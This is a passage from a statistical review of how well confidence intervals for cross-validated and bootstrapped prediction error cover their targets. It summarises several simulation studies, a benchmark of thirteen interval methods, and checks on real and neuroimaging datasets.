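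Their figures can be used to estimate how different intervals would perform, although they did not construct any. With five features and 50 observations, the bootstrap estimates from one dataset had a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, almost the same as that of the error of repeated ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. If both distributions are roughly normal, a 95% percentile interval from the bootstrap estimates would cover the fitted model's risk about 82% of the time, because the copies make its centre too low. Its width is nearly right, since an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations on either side of the ordinary estimate would cover the risk about 95% of the time.

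Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, found a smaller shift in a linear regression with ten features and 90 observations, where the bootstrapped error estimates were too low by 0.80 standard deviations of the cross-validation estimate. That shift alone would reduce the coverage of a percentile interval with the right width to about 87%. They describe the effect on the variance as less clear. They also point out an opposing bias, because the training folds of a bootstrap sample contain fewer distinct observations and produce worse models. Which bias is larger depends on the learner and the data.

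### Why coverage was 22.4% for decision trees

The lowest coverage reported for a full bootstrap comes from Roth. In a check on 1,761 real datasets, Roth reran five-fold cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples of each dataset. The nominal 95% intervals for AUC covered the value measured on held-out data 66.9% of the time for logistic regression and 22.4% for decision trees.

Roth argues that the intervals are far too narrow because trees are unstable. Trees are unstable, but it's hard to see why that would narrow a full bootstrap interval. If resampling changes the trees a great deal, the rerun estimates should vary more and the interval should widen. Instability should also harm other intervals for the same trees, but with Nadeau and Bengio's correction, Roth found coverage of 75.5% for trees and 75.9% for logistic regression. A gap of more than 40 points appeared only when the bootstrap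 introduced copies.

Copies would affect a tree much more than a logistic regression with few features, which cannot memorise single cases the way a tree can. A tree that grows until it fits every training case correctly labels nearly any test case with a copy in the training folds. If its error on other cases is 20%, and 55% of test entries have copies, its apparent error falls to about 9%. In a dataset of 500, that 11-point shift is six times the naive standard error. More data would make coverage worse, because the interval narrows while the share of copies stays the same.

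In another experiment that supports this account, Roth copied test rows into the training data and measured how much the AUC rose. With 10% duplication, the average rise was 1.11 standard deviations of the differences across datasets for decision trees and 0.44 for logistic regression. In raw AUC, the gap between the two models grew from 0.011 at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%. Five-fold cross-validation on a bootstrap sample leaves an even larger share of test entries with copies in the training data.

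Roth did not test whether duplicate copies caused the low coverage, so that explanation is an inference. It also assumes that the intervals came from the percentiles of the rerun estimates, which carry the full shift. Copies cannot account for all the missing coverage, since every method in Roth's comparison covered less than 90% of the time. Repeating the experiment with all copies of a row in the same fold would test whether copies are the main cause. If they are, coverage for trees should rise close to that for logistic regression.

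### Leaving out all copies of a case

Jiang, Varma and Simon (2008), in *Calculating Confidence Intervals for Prediction Error in Microarray Classification Using Resampling*, proposed bootstrap case cross-validation, a form of leave-one-out that removes every copy of an original case at once, so no test case has a copy in the training data. The analyst computes one error estimate for each bootstrap sample and uses percentiles of these estimates to form the interval.

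The models now train on fewer distinct cases than in ordinary leave-one-out, which tends to raise the estimated error. Jiang and colleagues found the plain percentile interval too conservative, covering the true error more often than its nominal rate. The BCa interval, which is supposed to improve on the percentile interval, covered the true error much too rarely. Their preferred method, which applies a simple bias reduction to the percentile interval, was mildly conservative in every setting they studied and outperformed the other methods on gene-expression data with small to moderate samples. Intervals that treated leave-one-out errors as independent also seriously undercovered the true error.

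This method takes a lot of computation. A bootstrap sample of the running dataset contains about 316 distinct patients, so each sample requires 316 model fits, and 1,000 samples require about 316,000.

### Splitting first and reducing the number of fits

Cai and colleagues split the original dataset into training and test parts before applying the bootstrap, so copies of the same observation can't appear in both. They then weight each observation by the number of times it appears in the bootstrap sample. They also adjust the size of the training part to offset some of the loss of distinct observations.

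Their target is the expected risk at the training size used in cross-validation. The limiting variance in their theory corresponds to O'Connell and Speiser's σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀, so it includes the variance due to refitting. The method also works for measures that are not averages of individual losses, such as AUC or the benefit of treating the patients a model selects.

The second change reduces computation. Averaging 200 random splits for each of 400 bootstrap samples would remove most of the split noise but require 80,000 model fits. Cai and colleagues use about 20 splits per sample, or 8,000 fits, and subtract the remaining noise:

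squared standard error = variance of the sample averages − (average variance between splits)/(splits per sample).

In the running example, single 90/10 splits have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so an average of 20 splits has split noise of 1.2 points. If the sampling standard deviation is 1.8 points, the averages from different bootstrap samples have a standard deviation of about 2.15 points. An interval based on that value would be 20% too wide. Subtracting the variance of the split noise brings the standard deviation back to 1.8.

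When computation allows only a few hundred model fits, one approach uses 20 bootstrap samples with 25 splits each. A standard error from so few samples is itself very noisy, so the method resamples the 20 sets of results to measure this noise and replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one. This correction requires no further model fits.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 90 observations each, measuring the average absolute error of a linear regression. The outcome depended on four features, out of ten in the version that used least squares and 1,000 in the version that used the Lasso with a fixed penalty. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the expected risk of models trained on 80 observations. The adjusted intervals use a smaller standard error because the weighted training sets contain fewer distinct observations and their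 results vary too much.

| Interval | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 bootstrap samples, unadjusted | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| 400 bootstrap samples, adjusted | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| 20 bootstrap samples, adjusted | 89.8% | 96.1% |
| 20 bootstrap samples, adjusted, larger multiplier | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Nested cross-validation | 91.8% | 91.2% |

The bootstrap intervals tended to cover too often, especially with 1,000 features. Although the method does not target the fitted model's own risk, its intervals with 400 samples covered that risk 92.5% of the time with ten features and 98.8% with 1,000. The larger multiplier for 20 samples restored coverage but widened the median interval by 11% to 37% across training sizes with ten features. The simulations included only linear models, so they don't show how the method performs for trees, where duplicated observations probably do the most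 harm.

### Intervals for optimism-corrected AUC

Medical researchers often correct a model's training performance instead of using cross-validation. Harrell's bootstrap correction fits a model to each bootstrap sample and measures its AUC on that sample and on the original data. The average difference estimates the optimism, which the analyst subtracts from the final model's AUC on its training data. An uncorrected interval is centred too high, but Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, observe that even leading medical journals commonly publish one with the corrected AUC.

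They propose two alternatives. The location-shifted interval is the percentile interval for the uncorrected AUC with both limits moved down by the estimated optimism. It requires no additional model fits, but it ignores the uncertainty in the optimism estimate. The two-stage interval uses a full bootstrap. Each bootstrap sample is bootstrapped again to compute a corrected AUC, and the interval's limits are percentiles of these corrected AUCs across many samples.

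The location-shifted and two-stage intervals differed only slightly in a logistic regression with eight predictors of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The uncorrected AUC was 0.819, with an interval from 0.788 to 0.858. Harrell's correction lowered the AUC to 0.810. The location-shifted interval ran from 0.779 to 0.849 and the two-stage interval from 0.777 to 0.850.

Noma and colleagues measured coverage in 56 simulated scenarios based on the same clinical trial, with 1,000 datasets in each. The models were logistic regressions with eight or 17 candidate predictors, and between 6% and 13% of patients died. The number of deaths per predictor ranged from one to 40. With eight predictors and a death rate of 12.5%, this means 64 to 2,560 patients. An interval counted as covering if it contained the fitted model's AUC on 500,000 new observations.

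Uncorrected intervals covered this target far too rarely in most scenarios, especially with few deaths per predictor or many predictors. Location-shifted intervals had around 95% coverage with about ten or more deaths per predictor, but clearly too little with one or three. Two-stage intervals had close to 95% coverage in every scenario with at least three deaths per predictor. With only one death per predictor, two-stage intervals using Harrell's correction covered the target too rarely, while those using the .632+ estimator remained valid.

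*Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* points out that these coverage rates combine misses on both sides. An interval that misses 5% of the time could always miss on the same side, which would make its lower or upper limit unreliable when used alone.

The two-stage method does not remove copies either. The first bootstrap sample contains them, so an entry left out of the second sample may still have a copy in that sample. If the software treats copies as separate patients, this happens to about 47% of the left-out entries. The good coverage in these simulations suggests that copies do little harm to a logistic regression with enough deaths per predictor, but it does not show that the same is true of a model that memorises its training cases.

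The method is also practical only for models that are quick to fit. Noma and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples at each stage in the heart attack example, which requires four million fits. On one processor, this would take about 11 hours at a hundredth of a second per fit and more than seven years at one minute per fit.

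## A benchmark of thirteen interval methods

For several of these methods, the only coverage figures come from the researchers who proposed them, and many of those figures are for linear models. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who proposed no method of their own, compared thirteen methods on the same data, and the models they tested included decision trees and random forests.

Twelve of the methods came from earlier papers: a single holdout split, the pooled cross-validation interval, Austern and Zhou's replace-one estimator, the corrected resampled t, the conservative Z, the 5×2 method, nested cross-validation, Efron and Tibshirani's intervals for the out-of-bag and .632+ errors, bootstrap case cross-validation, and the location-shifted and two-stage bootstraps. The thirteenth extended the replace-one estimator to repeated cross-validation.

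### How the benchmark measured coverage

In each trial, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues drew a dataset, fitted a model to it and computed the intervals. They measured the fitted model's risk on 100,000 further observations and recorded which intervals contained it. They ran 500 trials for each combination of data source, sample size, learner and loss, and used the average of the 500 risks as the expected risk.

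Samples ranged from 100 to 10,000 observations. To keep the 500 datasets from sharing observations, a source needed 5.1 million rows, including those for measuring the true risk. The only suitable public dataset they found was the Higgs data, which itself comes from a physics simulation, so they created the other 18 sources themselves:

- Seven imitate real tables, such as census records and electricity prices. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on each table's rows written out as text, and then had it generate new rows.
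- Three use the correlations between features in medical datasets on colon, breast and prostate cancer, with outcomes drawn from a logistic formula.
- Seven come entirely from formulas, four of them linear or logistic.
- One is a high-dimensional source for a separate experiment, with 100 to 6,400 features.

The generated tables resembled the originals fairly well. On the electricity data, a random forest trained on generated rows misclassified 20% of real cases, compared with 17% for a forest trained on real rows and 43% for always guessing the more common class.

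The full comparison covered four learners: linear or logistic regression, the same regressions with a ridge penalty, a decision tree, and a random forest of 50 trees. Three more, including a neural network and gradient boosting (which adds many small trees one after another), were tested only with the best interval methods because fitting them took a lot of computation. The study used eight losses, but the main results are for zero-one loss and squared error. The experiments took about 136 years of processor time, even though the slower interval methods ran only on samples of 100 and 500.

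### The two screening rules

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues screened 30 versions of the thirteen methods using two rules. A version's coverage could fall short of 95% by at most 10 percentage points on average, and its median interval width could be at most eight times the standard deviation of its point estimate. A perfectly calibrated 95% interval is about four times as wide as that standard deviation.

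Both rules are lenient. An interval whose standard error is about a quarter too small has 85% coverage, which just passes the coverage rule. An interval can be twice as wide as necessary and still pass the width rule. The width rule also tests calibration rather than precision, so a method with a very noisy estimate can pass with a very wide interval if the width matches the noise.

Six methods failed at least one of the rules: both replace-one methods, the out-of-bag and .632+ intervals, and the location-shifted and two-stage bootstraps. Bootstrap case cross-validation passed the width rule, and its coverage was acceptable on samples of 100, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues dropped it because other methods did as well with far less computation. With a random forest and 100 observations, it took 19 minutes per dataset, compared with four seconds for the corrected resampled t with 25 splits.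 With 500 observations, it would have needed more than 30,000 model fits.

### Were the rejected methods tested fairly?

The benchmark treated the replace-one methods fairly in one respect, by using the correctly scaled formula. In a separate simulation with linear regression, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues had confirmed that the published formula gave a standard error about √2 times the true one. Even the corrected method has to measure the effect of replacing observations in half of the data. With 100 observations, that leaves 50, and many models are much less stable at that size. The method was also slow, taking 219 seconds for a random forest on 500 observations.

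Much of the out-of-bag intervals' failure probably comes from an uncorrected upward bias in their standard error. The standard error is calculated from the estimated influence of each observation, and with few resamples, noise in those estimates inflates it. Efron and Tibshirani provided a correction, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left it out because it sometimes gave negative values with few resamples. They expected it to make little difference with many resamples.

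The running example suggests otherwise. If the training influences are zero, the true standard error is 1.8 points, but the uncorrected formula would give about 5.8 points with 100 resamples and 2.5 with 1,000. The problem grows with the dataset because there are more influences to estimate. The benchmark used at most 100 resamples for datasets of 10,000 observations, which would make the standard error about 14 times too large. The .632+ interval has the same fault because it rescales the out-of-bag standard error. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against either method when used with enough resamples or with the correction.

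The two-stage bootstrap ran with at most 200 outer and 10 inner resamples, because the recommended 1,000 or 2,000 outer resamples would have required too much computation. Even this reduced version needs 2,211 model fits.

The location-shifted bootstrap has a more basic problem with flexible learners, because it sets the interval's width from models' errors on their own training data. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly has a training error near zero in every resample, so the interval is far too narrow wherever it is centred. Noma and colleagues had found good coverage for logistic regressions with enough deaths per predictor, and such models cannot fit their training data that closely.

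### Methods that passed

Six methods remained, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues soon dropped the 5×2 method. Its coverage for random forests was about 90% in small samples and fell sharply as the samples grew. For the other learners, its coverage came close to 95% only with about 5,000 observations or more. They also dropped the leave-one-out version of the pooled interval, which did noticeably worse on small samples than the versions with fewer folds.

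The table compares the computing time and interval width of the five remaining methods. The times are the benchmark's averages for a random forest. The widths are calculated for the running example, with 500 observations and 80% accuracy, assuming the training influences are zero.

| Method | Model fits | Seconds, 10,000 observations | Half-width in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 90/10 holdout | 1 | 2.5 | 11.1 points |
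| Pooled, ten folds | 10 | 25 | 3.5 points |
| Corrected resampled t, 25 splits | 25 | 60 | 4.3 points |
| Nested, three repetitions of five folds | 75 | 120 | At least 3.5 points |
| Conservative Z, ten divisions with five splits | 105 | 105 | 6.7 points |

The number of fits is only a rough guide to computing time. The conservative Z needs more fits than nested cross-validation but takes less time on large datasets, because most of its models train on less than half of the data.

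The single holdout had reliable coverage, since a model's losses on separate test cases are independent and the textbook formula applies, but its estimates were less precise. With 1,000 observations from the Higgs data, the holdout estimate of a decision tree's error rate was typically off from the expected risk by 5.2 points, compared with 2.2 for five-fold cross-validation, 2.0 for nested cross-validation, 1.9 for the corrected resampled t and 2.7 for the conservative Z. The conservative Z did worse than the corrected t because it averaged five splits instead of 25.

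The pooled interval was the narrowest. Its average coverage was generally good but somewhat too low, and it failed for decision trees. Bayle and colleagues had proved that it covers the fold-average test error for stable models. The benchmark went beyond that result by also checking whether it covers the fitted model's risk and the expected risk.

The corrected resampled t interval had excellent average coverage with 90/10 splits, whatever the number of splits, but coverage fell with smaller training shares. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend at least 25 splits to keep the interval narrow, though the benchmark's intervals hardly narrowed beyond about 50. In the running example, the half-width is 5.6 points with 10 splits, 4.3 with 25 and 3.7 with 100.

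On samples of 100 and 500, nested cross-validation and the conservative Z had the most accurate coverage, with intervals only slightly too wide. These versions needed a lot of computation. Nested cross-validation used up to 200 repetitions and took 15 minutes per random forest on 500 observations. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues therefore reduced the computation in both methods, which gave the versions in the table, and ran these on the larger samples as well. Apart from a few outliers, both still had consistent coverage, as did the corrected resampled t. The conservative Z was slightly more accurate, but its intervals were wider.

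In their article on the nested method, Bates and colleagues multiply the estimated shift in the interval's centre by 1 + (K − 2)/K, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the accompanying software raises this factor to the power 1.5. For their benchmark, they used the version in the article. With five folds, the factor is 1.6 in the article and about 2.0 in the software, so anyone using the software gets a larger shift.

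### Risk and expected risk

Every method covered the fitted model's risk about as often as it covered the expected risk. Whether an estimate tracked the fitted model's risk or the expected risk more closely depended on the learner, and possibly on the data, rather than on the interval method. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues conclude that the methods they recommend are suitable for both risks.

The benchmark suggests that the variance from refitting was usually small compared with the variance from finite test data, at least for these learners and data sources, although larger differences are possible in theory. The published comparison averages over many data sources, so the choice of target could still matter for some learners.

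### Why more data can reduce coverage

In the benchmark, the pooled interval covered the final model's risk less often as the samples grew, because training on fewer observations than the final model made the risk estimates pessimistic. The effect was clearest in methods that train on a half or two thirds of the data, and in trees and forests, which kept improving with more data after the linear models had mostly stopped.

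An invented example shows how more data can make coverage worse. Suppose a random forest's error exceeds its eventual minimum by 10 points with 100 training observations, and that this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, to 3.2 points with 10,000. The standard error shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the square root. In the table, each interval is assumed to have exactly the right width, and a single loss to have a standard deviation of 0.4.

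| Share of data used for training | Sample size | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (five folds) | 100 | 0.6 points | 4.0 points | 95% |
| 80% (five folds) | 10,000 | 0.18 points | 0.40 points | 93% |
| 50% (one split) | 100 | 1.9 points | 5.7 points | 94% |
| 50% (one split) | 10,000 | 0.60 points | 0.57 points | 82% |

The bias shrinks, but more slowly than the width of the interval. Training on a larger share of the data reduces the bias, which is why Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues consider 90/10 the only sensible split for the corrected resampled t. The 5×2 method is the most susceptible to this bias because it trains on half of the data and takes its estimate from a single fold.

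### Decision trees

With decision trees, the pooled interval's coverage fell as the number of folds rose, and it was lowest for leave-one-out. Training size cannot explain this drop, because more folds mean larger training sets and less bias. The interval covered the trees' fold-average test error considerably better than it covered the final tree's risk.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suggest that trees with default settings may be too sensitive to single training observations. Changing one observation can alter a tree's first split and every split below it. Trees can therefore violate both the stability condition behind the pooled interval and the assumption of small joint effects that extends that interval to the final model's risk. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call for further research.

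The corrected resampled t also performed poorly with trees. On classification problems with 10,000 observations, its coverage for trees fell as the number of splits grew, although with 500 observations it stayed roughly constant. A correlation between splits higher than the correction assumes would produce such a decline. With the correlation of about 0.17 that Nadeau and Bengio measured for a tree, coverage would be about 91% with 10 splits, 88% with 25 and 86% with 100. For an unstable learner, adding splits may therefore make the interval more repeatable but less likely to cover its target.

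### Tuned neural networks

The neural network and gradient boosting experiments included tuning. For every split, an automatic search tried 50 settings using only that split's training data, so that the test cases could not influence the choice, and the model was then fitted with the best one. The search also adds randomness, because repeating it on the same data may choose different settings and produce a different model.

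Even the best interval methods did worse with these learners, and nested cross-validation with three repetitions did badly for tuned neural networks. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues point out that none of the thirteen methods explicitly accounts for randomness in model fitting.

With three repetitions, nested cross-validation also estimates its own error imprecisely. In the running example with five folds, it would average only 15 squared gaps. In roughly 30% of datasets, its estimate of the squared error would be negative, so it would fall back on the naive standard error. For a neural network whose results vary from one search to the next, the naive value may be much too small. More repetitions would reduce the noise, but every fit would require another search.

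### Data on which every method failed

Three regression sources defeated every method when the loss was squared error. Their outcomes contained extreme values, their features were strongly correlated, or both:

- In one artificial source, the features had no relation to the outcome, which occasionally took very large values. No learner had good coverage at any sample size.
- In data on the time needed to convert video files, coverage was poor in small samples but improved as the samples grew.
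- In data on protein structure, coverage was poor only for linear and ridge regression. For ridge regression, it became worse with more data.

A single 90/10 holdout failed on the same sources, so dependence between folds was not the main cause. To see how an interval can fail without such dependence, suppose, as an extreme case, that one observation in 1,000 has a squared error of 10,000 and all the others have a squared error of 1. The true average is then about 11. A test set of 50 misses the rare observations 95% of the time, and when it does, it gives an average of exactly 1 and an interval of zero width. Correcting for correlation cannot help, because the sample contains none of the large errors.

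Correlated features cause a different problem by making the coefficients of a linear regression unstable, so the fitted model's true error varies greatly from one sample to the next. On the protein data, the true errors of the two linear models varied considerably more between samples than those of the tree and the forest.

Capping large values of squared error, which limits the influence of outliers, considerably improved coverage on the three sources. But the capped loss measures something different, and a company that loses money in proportion to squared error still needs to know about the rare large errors that the cap removes. Among the three classification losses, log-loss had the worst coverage, and it is the only one without an upper limit. Percentage error also had poor coverage on two of the linear sources, probably because it becomes very large when the true outcome is close to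 zero.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left the three sources out of the main comparison after seeing these results, because poor coverage by every method would have obscured the differences between them. The recommendations therefore apply to data without such problems, and an analyst should check the outcome for extreme values before relying on any of the intervals.

### Recommended methods and their cost

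The recommendations depend on sample size. The fit counts include duplicates where nested cross-validation needs the same fit twice. Reusing those fits would reduce its totals from 625 to 375 and from 75 to 45.

| Sample size | Method | Settings | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nested cross-validation | At least 25 repetitions, five folds | 625 |
| Up to 100 | Conservative Z | 25 divisions, at least 10 splits | 510 |
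| Larger | Corrected resampled t | At least 25 splits of 90/10 | 25 |
| Larger | Nested cross-validation | Three repetitions, five folds | 75 |
| Larger | Conservative Z | Ten divisions, five splits | 105 |

The benchmark included no sample sizes between 100 and 500, so it does not show where in that range an analyst can safely switch to settings that need less computation. For the 500 patients in the running example, the corrected resampled t is the obvious starting point. It needs a third as many fits as the nested version with the fewest fits, and it gives a much narrower interval than the conservative Z.

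The R package mlr3inferr, from mlr-org, implements the three recommended methods along with the holdout and pooled intervals. According to its documentation, the holdout, pooled and nested intervals need a separate loss for every observation, while the corrected resampled t and the conservative Z need only one score per split. An analyst could therefore apply the latter two to AUC, but the benchmark did not measure their coverage for AUC.

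### How far the results generalise

The benchmark covers only independent observations, so it excludes time series and grouped data such as several images of one patient. Its outcomes are only numerical or two-class, and no sample is larger than 10,000 observations. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues never used stratified splits, which are common in practice and keep the class proportions the same in every part.

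The benchmark's main learners were also simpler than those many analysts use. The researchers chose each ridge penalty once per data source and sample size, kept it for all 500 datasets, and left the trees and forests largely at default settings. They ran too few experiments with tuned models to support recommendations for neural networks or boosting. More encouragingly, in the high-dimensional experiment with 500 observations, the three recommended methods' coverage stayed roughly constant as the number of features rose from 100 to 6,400, both for a random forest and for a logistic regression with a tuned Lasso penalty.

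The choice of data may favour the linear learners. In seven of the 18 sources in the main experiment, the outcome follows a linear or logistic formula, which is the form these learners assume. The seven generated tables are more varied, but they can reproduce only the patterns the language model learned from the originals.

Other researchers can test new methods under the same conditions because Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues have released their datasets, code and results. Their study appeared in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with a reproducibility certification. To add a method, a researcher needs to supply only its interval calculation and, if it splits the data in a new way, its splitting scheme, according to Ecosyste.ms' index page for the code, *Constructing CIs for 'the' Generalization Error*.

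## Checks on real datasets

Real datasets contain skewed outcomes, rare classes and odd relationships between features that a simulation may leave out. But each dataset is a single sample from a population nobody can observe, so the model's true error is unknown. Researchers instead set some observations aside and treat the model's error on them as the true error, although this measurement also has sampling error.

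The error in the held-out result lowers the measured coverage of even a correct 95% interval. Suppose the cross-validation estimate and the held-out result are both unbiased, with independent errors and the same standard error, σ. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so an interval of ±1.96σ extends only 1.96/√2 = 1.39 of those standard deviations on each side and contains the held-out result about 83% of the time. The figure would be 92% if the held-out set were four times as large as the data used for cross-validation, and 94% if it were ten times as large.

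### Coverage on about 1,800 datasets

Roth ran the largest check on real data, using public two-class datasets with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. For each dataset, Roth withheld half of the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and calculated a nominal 95% interval for AUC from the spread of the five fold scores. The multiplier was either 1.96 or 2.78, the t-distribution value for five measurements. Roth then recorded whether the interval contained the AUC on the withheld half.

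| Algorithm | Datasets | Coverage with 1.96 | Coverage with 2.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,833 | 56.3% | 71.9% |
| Random forest | 1,774 | 54.6% | 69.9% |
| Decision tree | 1,850 | 54.5% | 69.3% |

Overall coverage was 55% with the normal multiplier and 70% with the t multiplier. The 55% figure is based on 5,457 intervals, so chance could have shifted it by only one or two percentage points. But each dataset has just one interval per algorithm, so both figures are averages over many populations. Either could result from mediocre coverage on every dataset, or from good coverage on some and almost none on others.

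### How much of the shortfall is real

The withheld half is as large as the half used for cross-validation, so the "true" AUC measured on it is about as noisy as the estimate. A standard deviation estimated from five fold scores is also imprecise, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not correct for this. Both problems would reduce the measured coverage even if the fold scores were independent.

An approximate calculation gives the size of the effect. If the five fold scores are independent and normally distributed, the error of their mean divided by its estimated standard error follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The noise in the held-out AUC makes the difference √2 times as large, so each multiplier must be divided by √2, giving limits of 1.39 and 1.96. A value from this t-distribution lies within them 76% and 88% of the time, respectively.

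| | Multiplier 1.96 | Multiplier 2.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent folds, true AUC known exactly | 88% | 95% |
| Independent folds, held-out AUC as noisy as the estimate | 76% | 88% |
| Measured by Roth | 55% | 70% |

Nearly half of the 40-point shortfall in the headline figure therefore does not come from dependence between folds. About 21 points remain with the normal multiplier, and about 18 with the t multiplier. Both remainders are consistent with the two AUC values typically differing by about 2.3 naive standard errors, compared with 1.4 if the folds were independent. If the held-out AUC is as precise as assumed, the true standard error of the cross-validation estimate is about twice the naive one.

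Roth blames the shared training data and estimates that the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Two patterns do not fit that explanation well. Decision trees are much less stable than logistic regression, yet coverage was almost the same for both. Coverage also stayed at 56% or 57% in every size group, from datasets with fewer than 200 rows to those with 5,000 or more. These figures may come from logistic regression alone, since they match its coverage and number of datasets. If so, large-sample theory would predict that coverage rises towards 76% in the largest group.

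Dependence may therefore not be the only cause. If many of the datasets are easy to classify, for example, their AUC scores are close to 1 and skewed, and the standard deviation of five such scores can be far too small. To help separate the causes, a researcher could compute a textbook interval from an independent test set of the same size and count how often it contains the held-out AUC, but Roth did not include this control.

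### Wider intervals in the second comparison

Roth then compared six methods on 1,761 datasets, using three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation with logistic regression and decision trees. One method, the full bootstrap, had 22.4% coverage for trees, probably largely because of duplicated observations. The table shows four of the others. Its half-widths are in units of the standard deviation of the fold scores, assuming five scores per interval.

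| Interval | Half-width | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, multiplier 1.96 | 0.88 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Naive, multiplier 2.78 | 1.24 | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction, multiplier 1.96 | 1.31 | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Fold standard deviation, not divided by √5 | 1.96 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Roth recommends the last interval and calls it "Conservative-Z". It omits the division by √K in the fold recipe, so its width depends heavily on the number of folds. Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z is a different method, which divides the dataset into halves and compares their results. In the running example, with ten folds, Roth's interval is 80% ± 10.1 percentage points, about three times as wide as the naive interval. Bates and colleagues use nearly the same value as the upper limit for the standard error in nested cross-validation.

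Coverage of 87% may also not be 8 points too low, because the held-out AUC is itself noisy. A correct 95% interval would contain the held-out AUC 83% of the time if the estimate and the held-out AUC were equally noisy, and about 92% of the time if the estimate had twice the standard error, as the first comparison suggests. The undivided interval's coverage falls between these values, while the corrected interval's coverage, at about 76%, is below both.

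The multiplier in the third row is inferred. The sixth method combined Nadeau and Bengio's standard error with a t multiplier, and its coverage was identical to that of the plain correction for both algorithms. Roth suggests that different critical values happened to cancel out. But two intervals with the same centre and standard error have different widths if their multipliers differ, so the code more likely computed the same interval twice. A multiplier of 1.96 would explain why the correction did only slightly better than the naive t interval. With a multiplier of 2.78, the corrected interval's half-width would be 1.86, almost that of the undivided interval, and it would probably have covered the held-out AUC nearly as often. Roth has published the code but not the raw results.

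### Small brain-imaging studies

Many brain-imaging studies use cross-validation to test whether a model can use a scan to predict a diagnosis or what the person is looking at. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports a median sample size of 89 across 642 such studies.

In an earlier study, Varoquaux and colleagues measured the errors of cross-validation on real scans. They split each dataset in half, cross-validated on one half and used the other to estimate the true accuracy. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the difference between the two estimates were at least 10 percentage points from zero. Some of that difference was noise in the estimate of true accuracy, because the second half was as small as the first. Varoquaux therefore added a simulation that used a linear classifier with an accuracy of 75% and measured true accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 observations, the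 cross-validation errors still reached about 10 points in either direction.

The table compares Varoquaux's rule of thumb with the best possible case, a fixed model with 75% accuracy tested on independent cases. Both columns give ranges that contain 90% of the errors.

| Sample size | Varoquaux's range | Fixed model, independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±7 points |
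| 300 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having few test cases, and no correction for dependence can remove it. The rest comes from training the model on a small sample and reusing the data. On the simulated data, intervals from the standard error across folds were at most 0.7 times the correct width. A nominal 95% interval that narrow covers its target about 83% of the time.

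A public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans gave similar results. The organisers scored every entry on two separate test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and the two scores commonly differed by up to 15 points. Varoquaux halves this difference to get the error of a single score, but for two independent, equally precise scores the divisor should be √2, which gives about 11 points.

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* separates the effect of training size from that of test size, since the two sizes change together in ordinary cross-validation. The study used samples of various sizes from one dataset and a linear classifier with leave-one-out cross-validation. Small samples more often produced accuracy estimates that were badly wrong, mainly because the test sets were small rather than because the models had too little training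 data.

Large errors in accuracy estimates also make it easier for researchers to find a flattering result. Varoquaux took scans of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing gave accuracies between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On subsets of four sessions, some combinations reached 71%. Selective publication of such results could explain why studies with small samples tend to report higher accuracies, though larger studies also include more varied patients, who may be harder to classify.

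### Random seeds and tuning

Retraining a neural network on the same data gives a different model, because training starts from random weights and processes the observations in random order. Automatic tuning adds more randomness. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these effects on five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

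They varied one source of randomness at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and did 200 training runs for each source. To measure the effect of the data, they compared out-of-bag errors across bootstrap samples. To measure the effect of tuning, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three methods, trying up to 200 settings per search.

Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training data caused about as much variance as the initial weights, and tuning caused as much on average. The sources interact, so their variances do not simply add up. On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling the data was close to what the binomial formula predicts for a fixed model on a finite test set. This agrees with the brain-imaging evidence that the number of test cases matters most.

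The smaller sources can still make an interval for the final model too narrow. If each fold uses a new seed, cross-validation averages over ten seeds, but the final model has only one. In the running example, the pooled standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If changing the seed alters a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard error for the final model's accuracy is about 2.1 points, and a nominal 95% interval covers that accuracy about 91% of the time. If the standard deviation were 2 points, coverage would be about 80%. Testing the final model on separate data avoids this problem.

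Seeds matter much less for some learners. On Roth's tabular datasets, logistic regression gave the same result with every seed, and the AUC of random forests had a median standard deviation of only 0.0027 across seeds. Even so, using a new seed changed which algorithm looked better in 10.4% of comparisons.

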